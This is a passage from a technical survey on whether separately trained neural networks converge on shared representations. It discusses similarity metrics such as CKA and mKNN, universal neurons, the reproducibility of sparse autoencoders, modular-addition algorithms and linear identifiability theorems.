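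The measured overlap depends on the number of inputs as well as the criterion. Shi and colleagues measured mKNN at $k = 10$ on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. The median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the sets grew, but it again stayed nearly constant when $k$ grew in proportion to the set. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse in Koepke and colleagues' study to set size, since an input's ten nearest neighbors lie closer to it in a larger set. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' interpretation of the collapse as a lack of fine-grained agreement. On the same sets, copies of a small language model trained from different seeds showed almost no decline in overlap, and pairs of vision models showed a much slower decline than pairs of a vision and a language model. A larger set therefore reduces the overlap only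 when the models disagree about fine distinctions.

Minimum spanning trees are less global than they seem, because they always contain the connection between each input and its nearest neighbor. For four inputs on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 7, the tree connects 0 to 1, 1 to 5 and 5 to 7. The first and last connections join nearest neighbors, and only the one from 1 to 5 bridges two groups. In 136 pairs of vision and language models, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the connections shared by both models' trees joined nearest neighbors.

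Such connections were only slightly more common among the shared ones than in each tree as a whole, where they made up 84 to 85%. The models also shared more bridges than chance would predict in at least 93% of pairs, so they agree somewhat beyond nearest neighbors. But Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that the overlap of bridges grows with model size, which global convergence would require.

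To examine the calibration of CKA, they computed the rank correlation between model size and CKA for each family of language models, averaged over 17 vision models. As in the earlier studies, each score was the maximum over all pairs of layers.

| Language models | Number of weights | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
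| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

On LLaMA-1, calibration turned a rising trend into a falling one for the same representations. The chance level of CKA is higher for layers whose activations vary in more directions. After a search over layers, the calibration threshold depends on the highest chance level among all the layer pairs, even if the best real match is a different pair. For example, if a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30, and a larger one scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.45, their calibrated scores are $0.20/0.70 \approx 0.29$ and $0.10/0.55 \approx 0.18$, so the larger model now scores lower. This happens when the threshold grows faster than the score, as it did for LLaMA-1 but not for Pythia.

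When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at either the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in all four families. The search over layers may therefore explain why the trend disappeared in Gröger and colleagues' study. Searching before calibrating can't alone be the reason, because the trend on LLaMA-1 also reversed, to −0.88, when Shi and colleagues calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum. They had predicted that this would preserve the sign. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results also come from only three model sizes each, too few to rule out chance.

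Even at a fixed layer, the treatment of outliers can reverse the trend. Huh and colleagues cut off unusually large activations before measuring distances, because transformers often have a few that would otherwise dominate. With this step, the trends for BLOOMZ in the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92. Cutting off outliers is reasonable, but a trend whose sign depends on it is weak evidence about the whole representation.

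Vision and language models differ in which things they place farther apart, not just in how they stretch the scale of distances. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting one model's squared distances to the other's. A flexible curve that preserved the order of the distances explained almost nothing beyond a straight line, a median of about 0.1% of the discrepancy or less. This counts against a natural defense of the Platonic hypothesis, that the models order all distances the same way and only stretch the scale differently. Such stretching would lower CKA but leave every neighbor set and spanning tree intact.

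There is good evidence that vision and language models share broad neighborhoods, but only weak evidence that they share fine ones. It is unclear whether their overall geometry becomes more alike as the models grow. To settle this, researchers would need to test more model sizes per family, fix the choice of layers and preprocessing in advance, and scale up the vision models along with the language models.

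### Translation without paired examples

Huh and colleagues expect shared geometry to help find a map between two kinds of data without matched examples. Vec2vec, a method Jha and colleagues published in 2025, learns to map between two models' text embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to whole passages. It receives a collection of vectors from each model but no information about which vectors belong to the same text. It learns a map in each direction and relies on cycle consistency, meaning that a vector translated into the other space and back should end up where it started.

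Any invertible map satisfies cycle consistency, including one that matches every text with the wrong one, so the translated vectors must also be distributed like the real vectors of the other model. The correct match then has to follow from the shapes of the two clouds of points, which isn't always possible. If both clouds are the same rectangle of four points, for example, swapping left and right fits perfectly but matches every point with the wrong one. Translation succeeds only if the clouds have similar shapes that are irregular enough to rule out such mistakes.

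Success with vec2vec would be better evidence of shared geometry than a successful stitch, because the stitches that Smith and colleagues made between unrelated networks relied on training labels, which vec2vec doesn't use. But translation between text models involves only one kind of data. Other researchers have matched images with text without using known pairs. Koepke and colleagues object that they did so in restricted settings, such as sets of images from 100 classes, and that the results don't extend to realistic data. In such settings, a method may succeed even if the models' representations match only at the level of broad categories.

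### Shared representations in reasoning problems

Two models whose representations closely match in geometry may still use them differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, examined this in 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. They gave the models 800 problems, split equally among mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, and recorded the activations at the last word of each question. They based their main comparisons on the 14 smaller models.

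Usama and Chang found that models were more alike on problems that few of them solved than on problems that most of them solved. The average CKA between models was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. They suggest that hard problems spread a model's attention thinly over the whole question, which makes different models process it in similar ways. Their evidence is a correlation between attention and difficulty, so the cause remains uncertain.

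With so few problems per group, width inflates CKA. The chance level for 201 inputs and 3,000 independent activations is about 0.94. It is lower for real activations, but the scores of 0.897 and 0.830 still mean little without calibration. The difference between them is somewhat more credible because the groups are similar in size and neighbor overlap, which width doesn't inflate, was also higher for the hard problems (0.645 against 0.584). The pattern was clear for science and misconceptions, but it was negligible for common sense and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematical problems allow fewer correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike. They describe this explanation as post hoc and say it needs its own test.

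Usama and Chang then divided each model at the layer where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode a question similarly but produce answers differently. But they recorded all the activations before the first word of the answer, so the result is about late layers, not the writing of an answer. In another comparison, they report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

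To test whether models share information about their own success, Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict when one model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the activation directions that the probes used changed 1.5% of answers on the five problems that all 14 models had solved, and 5.5% in a larger test on problems that at least ten had solved. Usama and Chang infer that models share this information without using it, but the probe barely beat guessing, so the removed directions may have held little of it. A model can also find the answer without representing whether it will be right.

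The study's most useful result is its comparison with untrained models. On all 800 problems, pairs of models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained pairs. Neighbor overlap was also lower for trained pairs, at 0.435 compared with 0.592. Training therefore made language models less alike overall on these problems, although what they share afterwards may be more meaningful than what they shared before. Similarity between untrained networks should matter less when comparing images with captions, because pixels and words have little in common that random weights could preserve.

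### The world or human records of it

Even if models converge, they may be converging on how people record the world rather than on the world itself. People choose what to photograph and write about, so the images and texts on the internet reflect the same interests. Koepke and colleagues therefore consider agreement about broad categories unsurprising. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias in model design, since researchers often try to build systems that reason like people and the available hardware favors certain designs.

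*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that models converge on language in particular. It compares 58 models across three kinds of data, using a score that can change when the two models being compared are swapped, and finds that the alignment consistently points toward language. The paper suggests that this happens because language imposes a compressed structure on experience, but calls this an interpretation, not a proof. The direction might also arise because a caption leaves out most of what an image contains, in which case the score would reflect that difference in detail rather than convergence on language.

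Huh and colleagues' best reply is an experiment with colors. They counted how often pairs of colors appear close together in photographs and used the counts to place the colors in a three-dimensional space. They did the same with the distances between 20 color words in two language models. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive color. The photographs contained no color words, so the agreement can't come from language alone. But people chose what to photograph, and color words reflect human vision, so the agreement may still come partly from how people record the world.

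The modest reading of the hypothesis avoids this problem because it makes no claim about reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* suggests that a stronger version might require examining how models use their representations in tasks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but notes that researchers disagree about what models are converging to. Measurements that people neither selected nor described would provide a better test. Robotics relies more on sensor data than on internet text or photographs, but according to Huh and colleagues, it doesn't yet have a standard way of representing the state of the world.

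## Neurons, features and algorithms that recur across runs

Researchers have scored the similarity of whole layers in separately trained networks, and have also looked for matching neurons, features and algorithms. Algorithms are the hardest to match, because the steps of the computation must agree as well as its components.

### Matching single neurons

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture but different random starting weights. The networks' accuracies differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Li and colleagues ran the same images through all four and correlated every unit in a layer of one network with every unit in the same layer of another.

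They then paired the units in two ways. Greedy matching pairs each unit with the unit in the other network that it correlates with most, even if that unit already has a partner. One-to-one matching gives every unit a different partner and maximizes the sum of the correlations. Suppose unit A1 correlates at 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 correlates at 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Greedy matching pairs both with B1. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.6, whereas pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 would total 1.0. The two methods mostly agreed, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner often had a much lower correlation. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six units for faces where another uses five, which leaves the sixth without a counterpart.

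In the first layer, 17% of units had no match in the other network with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth. In the first two layers, a few units in one network could often predict a unit in the other (4.7 on average in the first layer and 2.5 in the second). Li and colleagues concluded that small groups of units cover the same subspaces in different networks, but divide them among the units differently. Their evidence for shared subspaces comes from the early layers, because even an unrestricted linear map predicted poorly in the deeper ones. They couldn't explain why it did.

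### Universal neurons in language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied the same idea to copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, that differed only in their seeds. They recorded every feed-forward neuron on 100 million tokens and scored neuron $i$ by its excess correlation,

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{ij}^{m}\Big),$$

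where $M$ is the set of other copies and $\rho_{ij}^m$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of copy $m$. The second term repeats the matching after a random mixing of the layer's axes, much like Kapoor and colleagues' rotation test. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its score exceeded 0.5.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Most of these neurons had clear roles. Many responded to one word, and for 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responded to the letter itself and to words beginning with it. Others tracked the previous token, the position in the text, grammatical forms, or topics such as medicine.

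Gurnee and colleagues also examined how neurons affect later computations. Some raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and others lower it. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise probabilities became more common from about halfway through the network, and neurons that lower them outnumbered them at the very end. The mix of roles at each depth therefore recurred, even though few individual neurons did. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports a similar regularity in timing, with attention to the previous token beginning to develop at around 1,000 training steps in every seed of Pythia-14M.

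A later study of GPT-2 small, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025), found slightly higher shares. A quarter of the way through training, 4.7% of neurons were universal, and at three quarters 5.7% were. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 at the later point doubled the share to 11.3%, so the exact figure means little. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

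Nandan and colleagues also report that silencing all universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while silencing all the others changed them very little. If this is right, GPT-2 hardly needs about 94% of its feed-forward neurons, which is hard to believe. The experiment needs repeating with control groups of the same size.

### Shared neurons in larger models

Gurnee and colleagues suspected that universal neurons become rarer as models grow, but had too few models to test this. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared language models of up to 30 billion parameters from four families, including Pythia and Qwen-2.5. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most strongly correlated neuron. This criterion is looser than Gurnee and colleagues' because it requires no minimum correlation,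 but the models being compared differ in more than their random seeds.

The number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. At these exponents, a fiftyfold increase in neurons, roughly the range in the study, would give 7 to 15 times as many matches, but the share of neurons with a match would fall to between 14% and 31% of its earlier level. Vision models gave similar exponents. Untrained networks produced few matches and no trend, so the growth doesn't come simply from having more neurons to choose from.

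Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent as the result of competition for neurons. Suppose the $r$-th most important feature has importance $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$, and let $s_r$ measure how cleanly one neuron isolates it. The network gains $r^{-\beta}\log(1+s_r)$ from each feature and has a total budget for cleanliness proportional to its number of neurons, $N$. At the best allocation, a little more budget brings the same gain wherever the network spends it, so $r^{-\beta}/(1+s_r)$ is constant and

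$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

up to some rank $r_0$. Features beyond that rank stay mixed. The total budget this requires grows as $r_0^\beta$, so $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 2$, a network needs four times as many neurons to isolate twice as many features.

The measured exponents correspond to $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. Dravid and colleagues assume this distribution of importance, so the exponents alone don't test the explanation. A better test is its other prediction, that as networks grow, matched neurons should respond more selectively to a single thing while the rest keep responding to a mixture of things. The measurements agree with this in both language and vision models. For example, one matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B picked out JavaScript functions from a mixed collection of code with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 would mean no missed or false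 detections.

### Sparse autoencoders and their seeds

The low share of recurring neurons may partly reflect a poor choice of unit. Superposition can hide shared features from neuron matching, just as it can lower CKA. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to separate the features first, by rebuilding an activation vector $h$ from a dictionary of directions:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

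Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction, and $z$ holds the strength of each direction in $\hat{h}$. The function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the $k$ largest. Training minimizes the difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has units, so features that share units can have separate directions.

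But an SAE is also a trained network that starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 directions and the same data in the same order. They matched the directions one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a direction as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the directions were shared, and the figure was 30% for SAEs with more directions trained on Llama 3 8B.

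Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched directions only slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the directions in each appeared in none of the other eight. Some of the unmatched directions had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single SAE leaves out features that researchers could interpret. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the network's own features.

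### Unstable directions in a recurring region

A direction can be missing from a new dictionary because the new SAE missed that region of activation space, or because it covered the same region with different directions. In four dimensions, for example, one SAE might use the four axes, and another the directions (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Both sets span the whole space, but the cosine between any axis and any direction in the second set is 0.5 or −0.5, so no pair matches at a threshold of 0.7.

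Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. For each decoder direction, they measured the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a similar one. About 52% of directions reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% in at most 5%. This test was easier to pass than Paulo and Belrose's, because it compared only decoder directions and used dictionaries half the size.

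Unstable directions were active less often than stable ones and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them also harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable ones did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their lower activity. The unstable directions did recur as a group, however, in that the main directions of variation among those of one SAE also described those of other SAEs well.

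Gerasimov and colleagues show how this can happen in a simulation. They built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features, of which 20 lay in a common plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but directions in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. In GPT-2, however, the unstable directions spread over the equivalent of 59 to 65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable ones. That is a much larger share of the space than the simulated plane occupies, so the region's recurrence is a weaker finding than the word "subspace" may suggest. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that the mechanism explains every unstable direction.

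The design of the SAE also affects stability. These are some of their results for the same layer and dictionary size:

| SAE type | Active directions per token | Explained variance | Directions in at most 5% of runs | Directions in at least 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
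| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per direction) | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The last two rows show equally good reconstruction of the activations, but the TopK SAE has about three times the other's share of unstable directions. With longer training, this share fell at first and then stayed at around 8%. According to a survey that Shi and colleagues cite, reproducibility depends on the SAE's objective, its initialization and the level of comparison. Shi and colleagues expect the initialization and any penalty on the weights to matter more for single directions than for the subspaces around them, but they haven't tested this on SAEs.

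Theory doesn't guarantee a unique dictionary either. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), data can determine the strengths of the directions only under certain conditions, for example if no two directions are too similar, and researchers know little about whether SAEs meet them. Even with the right dictionary, the SAE's simple encoder may be unable to find the best solution.

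### Separating the tool from the network

Each of these experiments kept the network fixed, so the instability comes from the SAEs. SAEs trained on two different networks will differ because of this instability as well as any real difference between the networks, so a researcher needs a baseline from two SAEs trained on one network. If those two share 42% of their directions, and SAEs on different networks share 40%, the networks may have nearly the same features. Different networks also have different axes, so the comparison has to use the directions' activity on the same inputs instead of their cosine similarities.

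*PhysSAE* (2026) varied the seeds of both the networks and the SAEs, using networks that solve equations from physics. SAEs trained on the same network had poorly matched directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.35. But the measured localization of causal effects was stable across separately trained networks. SAEs whose directions vary between runs can therefore still support a reproducible conclusion, as long as it doesn't depend on individual directions.

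Control experiments can also show whether stable directions reflect training. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable directions disappeared. An automatic system could still write plausible descriptions of many of the directions from this untrained model, so a convincing description is poor evidence that a feature will recur.

Crosscoders avoid the matching step. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in 2024, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder reads the activations of models A and B on the same input and computes one set of strengths $z_i$. Each entry $i$ in its dictionary has two directions, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, one for rebuilding each model's activations. In the original form, training minimizes

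$$\lVert h^A - \hat{h}^A\rVert^2 + \lVert h^B - \hat{h}^B\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i\big(\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert\big).$$

If both directions of an entry are long, the models share the feature. If one has shrunk to nearly zero, the feature seems to belong only to the other model.

This reading can be wrong in two ways. Suppose both models have a feature of strength $z$ and both directions have length 1. One shared entry adds $2z$ to the penalty, and two separate entries that are always active together add the same amount, $z + z$, so the objective doesn't favor one shared feature over two apparently exclusive ones. The penalty can also shrink a weak direction to zero even though the feature is present in both models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found both errors when comparing a language model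 before and after chat training. Limiting the number of active entries reduced these errors, because a shared entry then takes up one place while two separate entries take up two. Crosscoders also start from random weights, so a researcher still has to check whether their dictionaries recur across runs.

### Addition on a circle

Matching neurons or features doesn't show that two networks compute in the same way. Modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit $p$, is small enough for researchers to work out whole algorithms. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task with $p = 113$ and found that it placed the numbers on circles. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi k a/p$. Adding two numbers then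 means adding their angles, for which the network can use

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

and the matching identity for the sine. Each possible answer $c$ gets the score $\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$, which is highest for the right one.

The frequency changes the order of the numbers around the circle but not the result. For 9 + 5 on the 12-hour clock:

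| | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of 9 | 270° | 270° |
| Angle of 5 | 150° | 30° |
| Sum of the angles | 60° | 300° |
| Number at that angle | 2 | 2 |

With $p = 113$, one circle isn't enough in practice. At frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and the number next to it scores 0.998, a difference that small errors can hide. The network therefore adds the scores from a few frequencies. With frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores −1.97.

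Separate runs end up with different frequencies, and the task doesn't favor any of them. Because 113 is prime, we can multiply every number by 5, or any other number from 1 to 112, and the addition table stays correct under the new labels. This relabelling turns one frequency into another. The network receives each number only as an arbitrary symbol, so all 56 distinct frequencies are equally good, and the random start determines which ones it uses.

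The way networks add the angles varies too. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the multiplication above the "clock" and describe an alternative, the "pizza". A pizza network averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint is

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right)\cdot\left(\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\ \sin\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\right),$$

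so it lies on the line through the center at half the summed angle, and doubling the angle gives the answer. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies at 210°, and that of 11 and 3 at 30°. Both double to 60°, the position of 2, which is the right answer for both sums.

Unlike the clock, the pizza procedure fails on a circle where the two numbers lie opposite each other, because their midpoint is at the center and carries no information about the sum. A pizza network then depends on its other frequencies, so its confidence varies with the difference between the two inputs. Researchers can use this pattern to tell the two procedures apart without inspecting a network's internals. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to the architecture or the starting weights could switch a network from one procedure to the other, and that some networks used several procedures in parallel.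 Clock and pizza networks both use a set of circles and give an answer that depends on the sum of the angles.

### Combining permutations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the analysis to other groups, which are sets of operations that one can combine and undo. One of them consists of the 120 ways to reorder five items. They propose that a network assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each operation $a$, such that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the operations. The score of a candidate answer $c$ is then

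$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big),$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For the right answer, the product is the identity matrix, which gives the highest score. If the matrices simply move the items, the score counts the items on which the candidate agrees with the correct reordering. The right answer scores 5, and an answer with two items swapped scores 3. Modular addition is the special case in which the matrices are rotations.

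Most groups allow several such sets of matrices, and separate runs learned different selections in different orders. Chughtai and colleagues call this mixed evidence for universality, because the theory predicts the family of possible solutions but not which members a given run will learn. The relabelling argument doesn't explain this variation for reorderings of five items, because relabelling the items leaves each kind of matrix unchanged and so can't turn one kind into another.

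Stander, Yu and colleagues studied similar networks in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and explained them differently. They found neurons that sort the group's operations into cosets, the equal-sized blocks that a smaller group inside it divides it into. For example, all reorderings that move item 1 to position 3 form one coset. If $b$ moves item 1 to position 3, and $a$ moves whatever is in position 3 to position 4, then doing $b$ and then $a$ moves item 1 to position 4. Enough facts of this kind identify the answer without matrix multiplication.

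The two accounts are hard to separate because they predict much of the same structure in the weights. An entry in the matrix of a reordering is 1 exactly when the reordering moves a particular item to a particular position, so the entry also shows whether the reordering belongs to a particular coset. Finding traces of the matrices in a network therefore doesn't show that the network multiplies them. To decide between the accounts, researchers have to examine what the intermediate neurons compute. They also can't say that two runs share an algorithm until it is clear what each run computes.

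### Numbers in language models

Language models learn about numbers from text, where the symbols aren't interchangeable. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix. The helix combines circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 with a straight line for size, and the models add using a version of the clock algorithm. Levy and Geva (2025) found a separate circle for each decimal digit. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) claims more generally that different language models learn similar number representations.

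Decimal notation could explain the shared periods. Numbers with the same last digit differ by a multiple of 10, and the periods 2 and 5 divide 10. Text therefore favors the same few frequencies in every model, unlike the modular addition task. The agreement may then reflect how people write numbers more than any property of the numbers themselves. Training models on text that uses another base would test this. In base 12, the periods should shift to 12 and its divisors if notation is the cause.

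### What a transferable explanation has to describe

A layer-wide score can miss a shared algorithm. Suppose two modular addition networks each place the 113 numbers on five circles of equal size, one per frequency. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated across all 113 numbers, so the CKA between the two sets of number vectors equals the fraction of circles they share. If each run picked five of the 56 frequencies at random, two runs would share 0.45 circles on average, for a mean CKA of about 0.09. Most pairs would score exactly 0, even though both networks add numbers by adding angles.

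For modular addition, the recurring unit is a family of solutions, so an explanation of one network applies to another only after a researcher has found the new network's frequencies and procedure. For many SAE directions, the recurring unit is at best a subspace, and an explanation should describe what the subspace carries rather than name a direction within it. Single directions and neurons also recur, but mainly those that matter most to the reconstruction or respond most cleanly. A theorem shows that, under stricter conditions, aligned layers imply aligned units, but GPT-2 models trained from different seeds are far from that case, with only a few percent of their neurons matching.

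## When equal predictions force equal representations

Two networks can add numbers correctly while representing them on entirely different circles, so equal answers don't force equal representations. If both networks must also assign the same probability to each possible answer, right or wrong, the requirement is much stronger, and it forces their representations in the last hidden layer to be the same up to a linear map.

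### The theorem for the last layer

Most language models and classifiers end in the same way. The last hidden layer turns the input $x$ into a list of $M$ numbers, $f(x)$, and the network has a vector $g(y)$ of the same length for each possible output $y$. The probability of an output is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}.$$

In a language model, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is a possible next token. In a classifier, the vectors $g(y)$ are the weights of the final layer. The products $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ are the network's logits.

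*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) showed that GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and several image models trained without labels all have this form, and proved that the form leaves the last layer very little freedom. The proof needs a diversity condition, which says that for a chosen output $y_0$, there must be $M$ other outputs $y_i$ whose differences $g(y_i) - g(y_0)$ are linearly independent. The embeddings $f(x)$ must also span all $M$ dimensions.

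Suppose a second network, with $f'$ and $g'$, gives the same probabilities for every input and every output. Take the logarithm of the ratio between $p(y_i \mid x)$ and $p(y_0 \mid x)$ in each network. The sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves

$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(y_i) - g(y_0)\big) = f'(x)\cdot\big(g'(y_i) - g'(y_0)\big).$$

There is one such equation for each of the $M$ outputs. If the matrices $L$ and $L'$ hold the differences as columns, the equations together read $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$. Diversity makes $L$ invertible, so

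$$f(x) = A f'(x), \qquad A = (L^\top)^{-1} L'^\top.$$

The same matrix $A$ works for every input. It is invertible, because a matrix that flattened some direction would prevent $f(x)$ from filling all $M$ dimensions.

The earlier layers can have any architecture, as long as both networks have the same outputs and the same $M$. But the theorem doesn't cover the representations inside those layers, where most of the computation happens, and extending it to them is an open problem.

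Diversity requires at least $M + 1$ outputs. GPT-2 easily meets this requirement, with about 50,000 tokens and 768 to 1,600 dimensions, depending on the version. A standard ResNet-50 for ImageNet doesn't, because its last hidden layer has 2,048 units and there are only 1,000 classes. The differences between its output vectors span at most 999 dimensions. The other 1,049 or more dimensions have no effect on the predictions, like the spare unit added to network A in the first section, so two ResNet-50s with the same predictions could represent completely different things in them.

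When the theorem applies, linear probes transfer. A probe that reads a variable from $f$ in the direction $w$ can read it from $f'$ in the direction $A^\top w$, since $w\cdot f(x) = (A^\top w)\cdot f'(x)$. Distances between inputs, however, can change a great deal. Take two networks with three outputs and four inputs, where the second network stretches one axis of the embeddings by ten and shrinks the same axis of the output vectors to compensate:

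| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of the four inputs | (±2, ±1) | (±2, ±10) |
| Output vectors | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | (1, 0), (0, 0.1), (0, 0) |
| Logits when both coordinates are positive | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Probabilities for that input | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Nearest neighbor of that input | (2, −1) | (−2, 10) |

The predictions agree for all four inputs, and the mean canonical correlation is 1. But CKA is only 0.28, and with one neighbor per input, mKNN is 0. The theorem therefore doesn't support Huh and colleagues' claim about shared distances, even for models with identical predictions. It also doesn't determine which of the many equivalent solutions training reaches.

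Roeder and colleagues tested the theorem on the four published sizes of GPT-2. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model, reduced the activations to between 16 and 768 main directions, and computed canonical correlations for every pair of models. The last layers were more strongly correlated than any of the three earlier layers they tested. Chance similarity is unlikely to explain the difference, because they used the same number of directions for every layer. But the four models have different widths and make different predictions, so the experiment only approximates the theorem's conditions. In smaller image models trained without labels, they also found that linear similarity rose with training time, amount of data and hidden-layer width (from 64 to 8,192 units).

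### Nearly equal predictions

Separately trained networks never make exactly the same predictions. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over inputs:

$$d_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p'(y \mid x)}.$$

The divergence is how far the second network's error would be above the minimum if we trained it on outputs drawn from the first. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small divergence doesn't guarantee that the representations are nearly linearly related.

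Their construction works with as few as four classes in two dimensions. In the first network, classes A, B, C and D have output vectors of length $\rho$ that point east, north, west and south. Each input has an embedding of length 1 that points in the direction of its class. The second network is the same except that B and C have traded places, along with the embeddings of their inputs. For an input of class A, the logits for the four classes are $(\rho, 0, -\rho, 0)$ in the first network and $(\rho, -\rho, 0, 0)$ in the second. The other classes work out the same way, and the divergence comes to

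$$d_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\rho\,(1 - e^{-\rho})}{e^{\rho} + 2 + e^{-\rho}}.$$

| Length $\rho$ | Probability of the right class | Divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.015 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

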